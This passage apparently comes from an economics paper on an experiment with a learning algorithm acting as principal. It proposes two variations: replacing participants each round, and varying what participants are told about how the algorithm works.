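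Two further variations would test the assumptions about behaviour. Replacing the participant after every round would show how much of the rent depends on participants looking ahead. Telling some participants exactly how the algorithm works and others only that it learns from their choices would show how much depends on their understanding of the principal.
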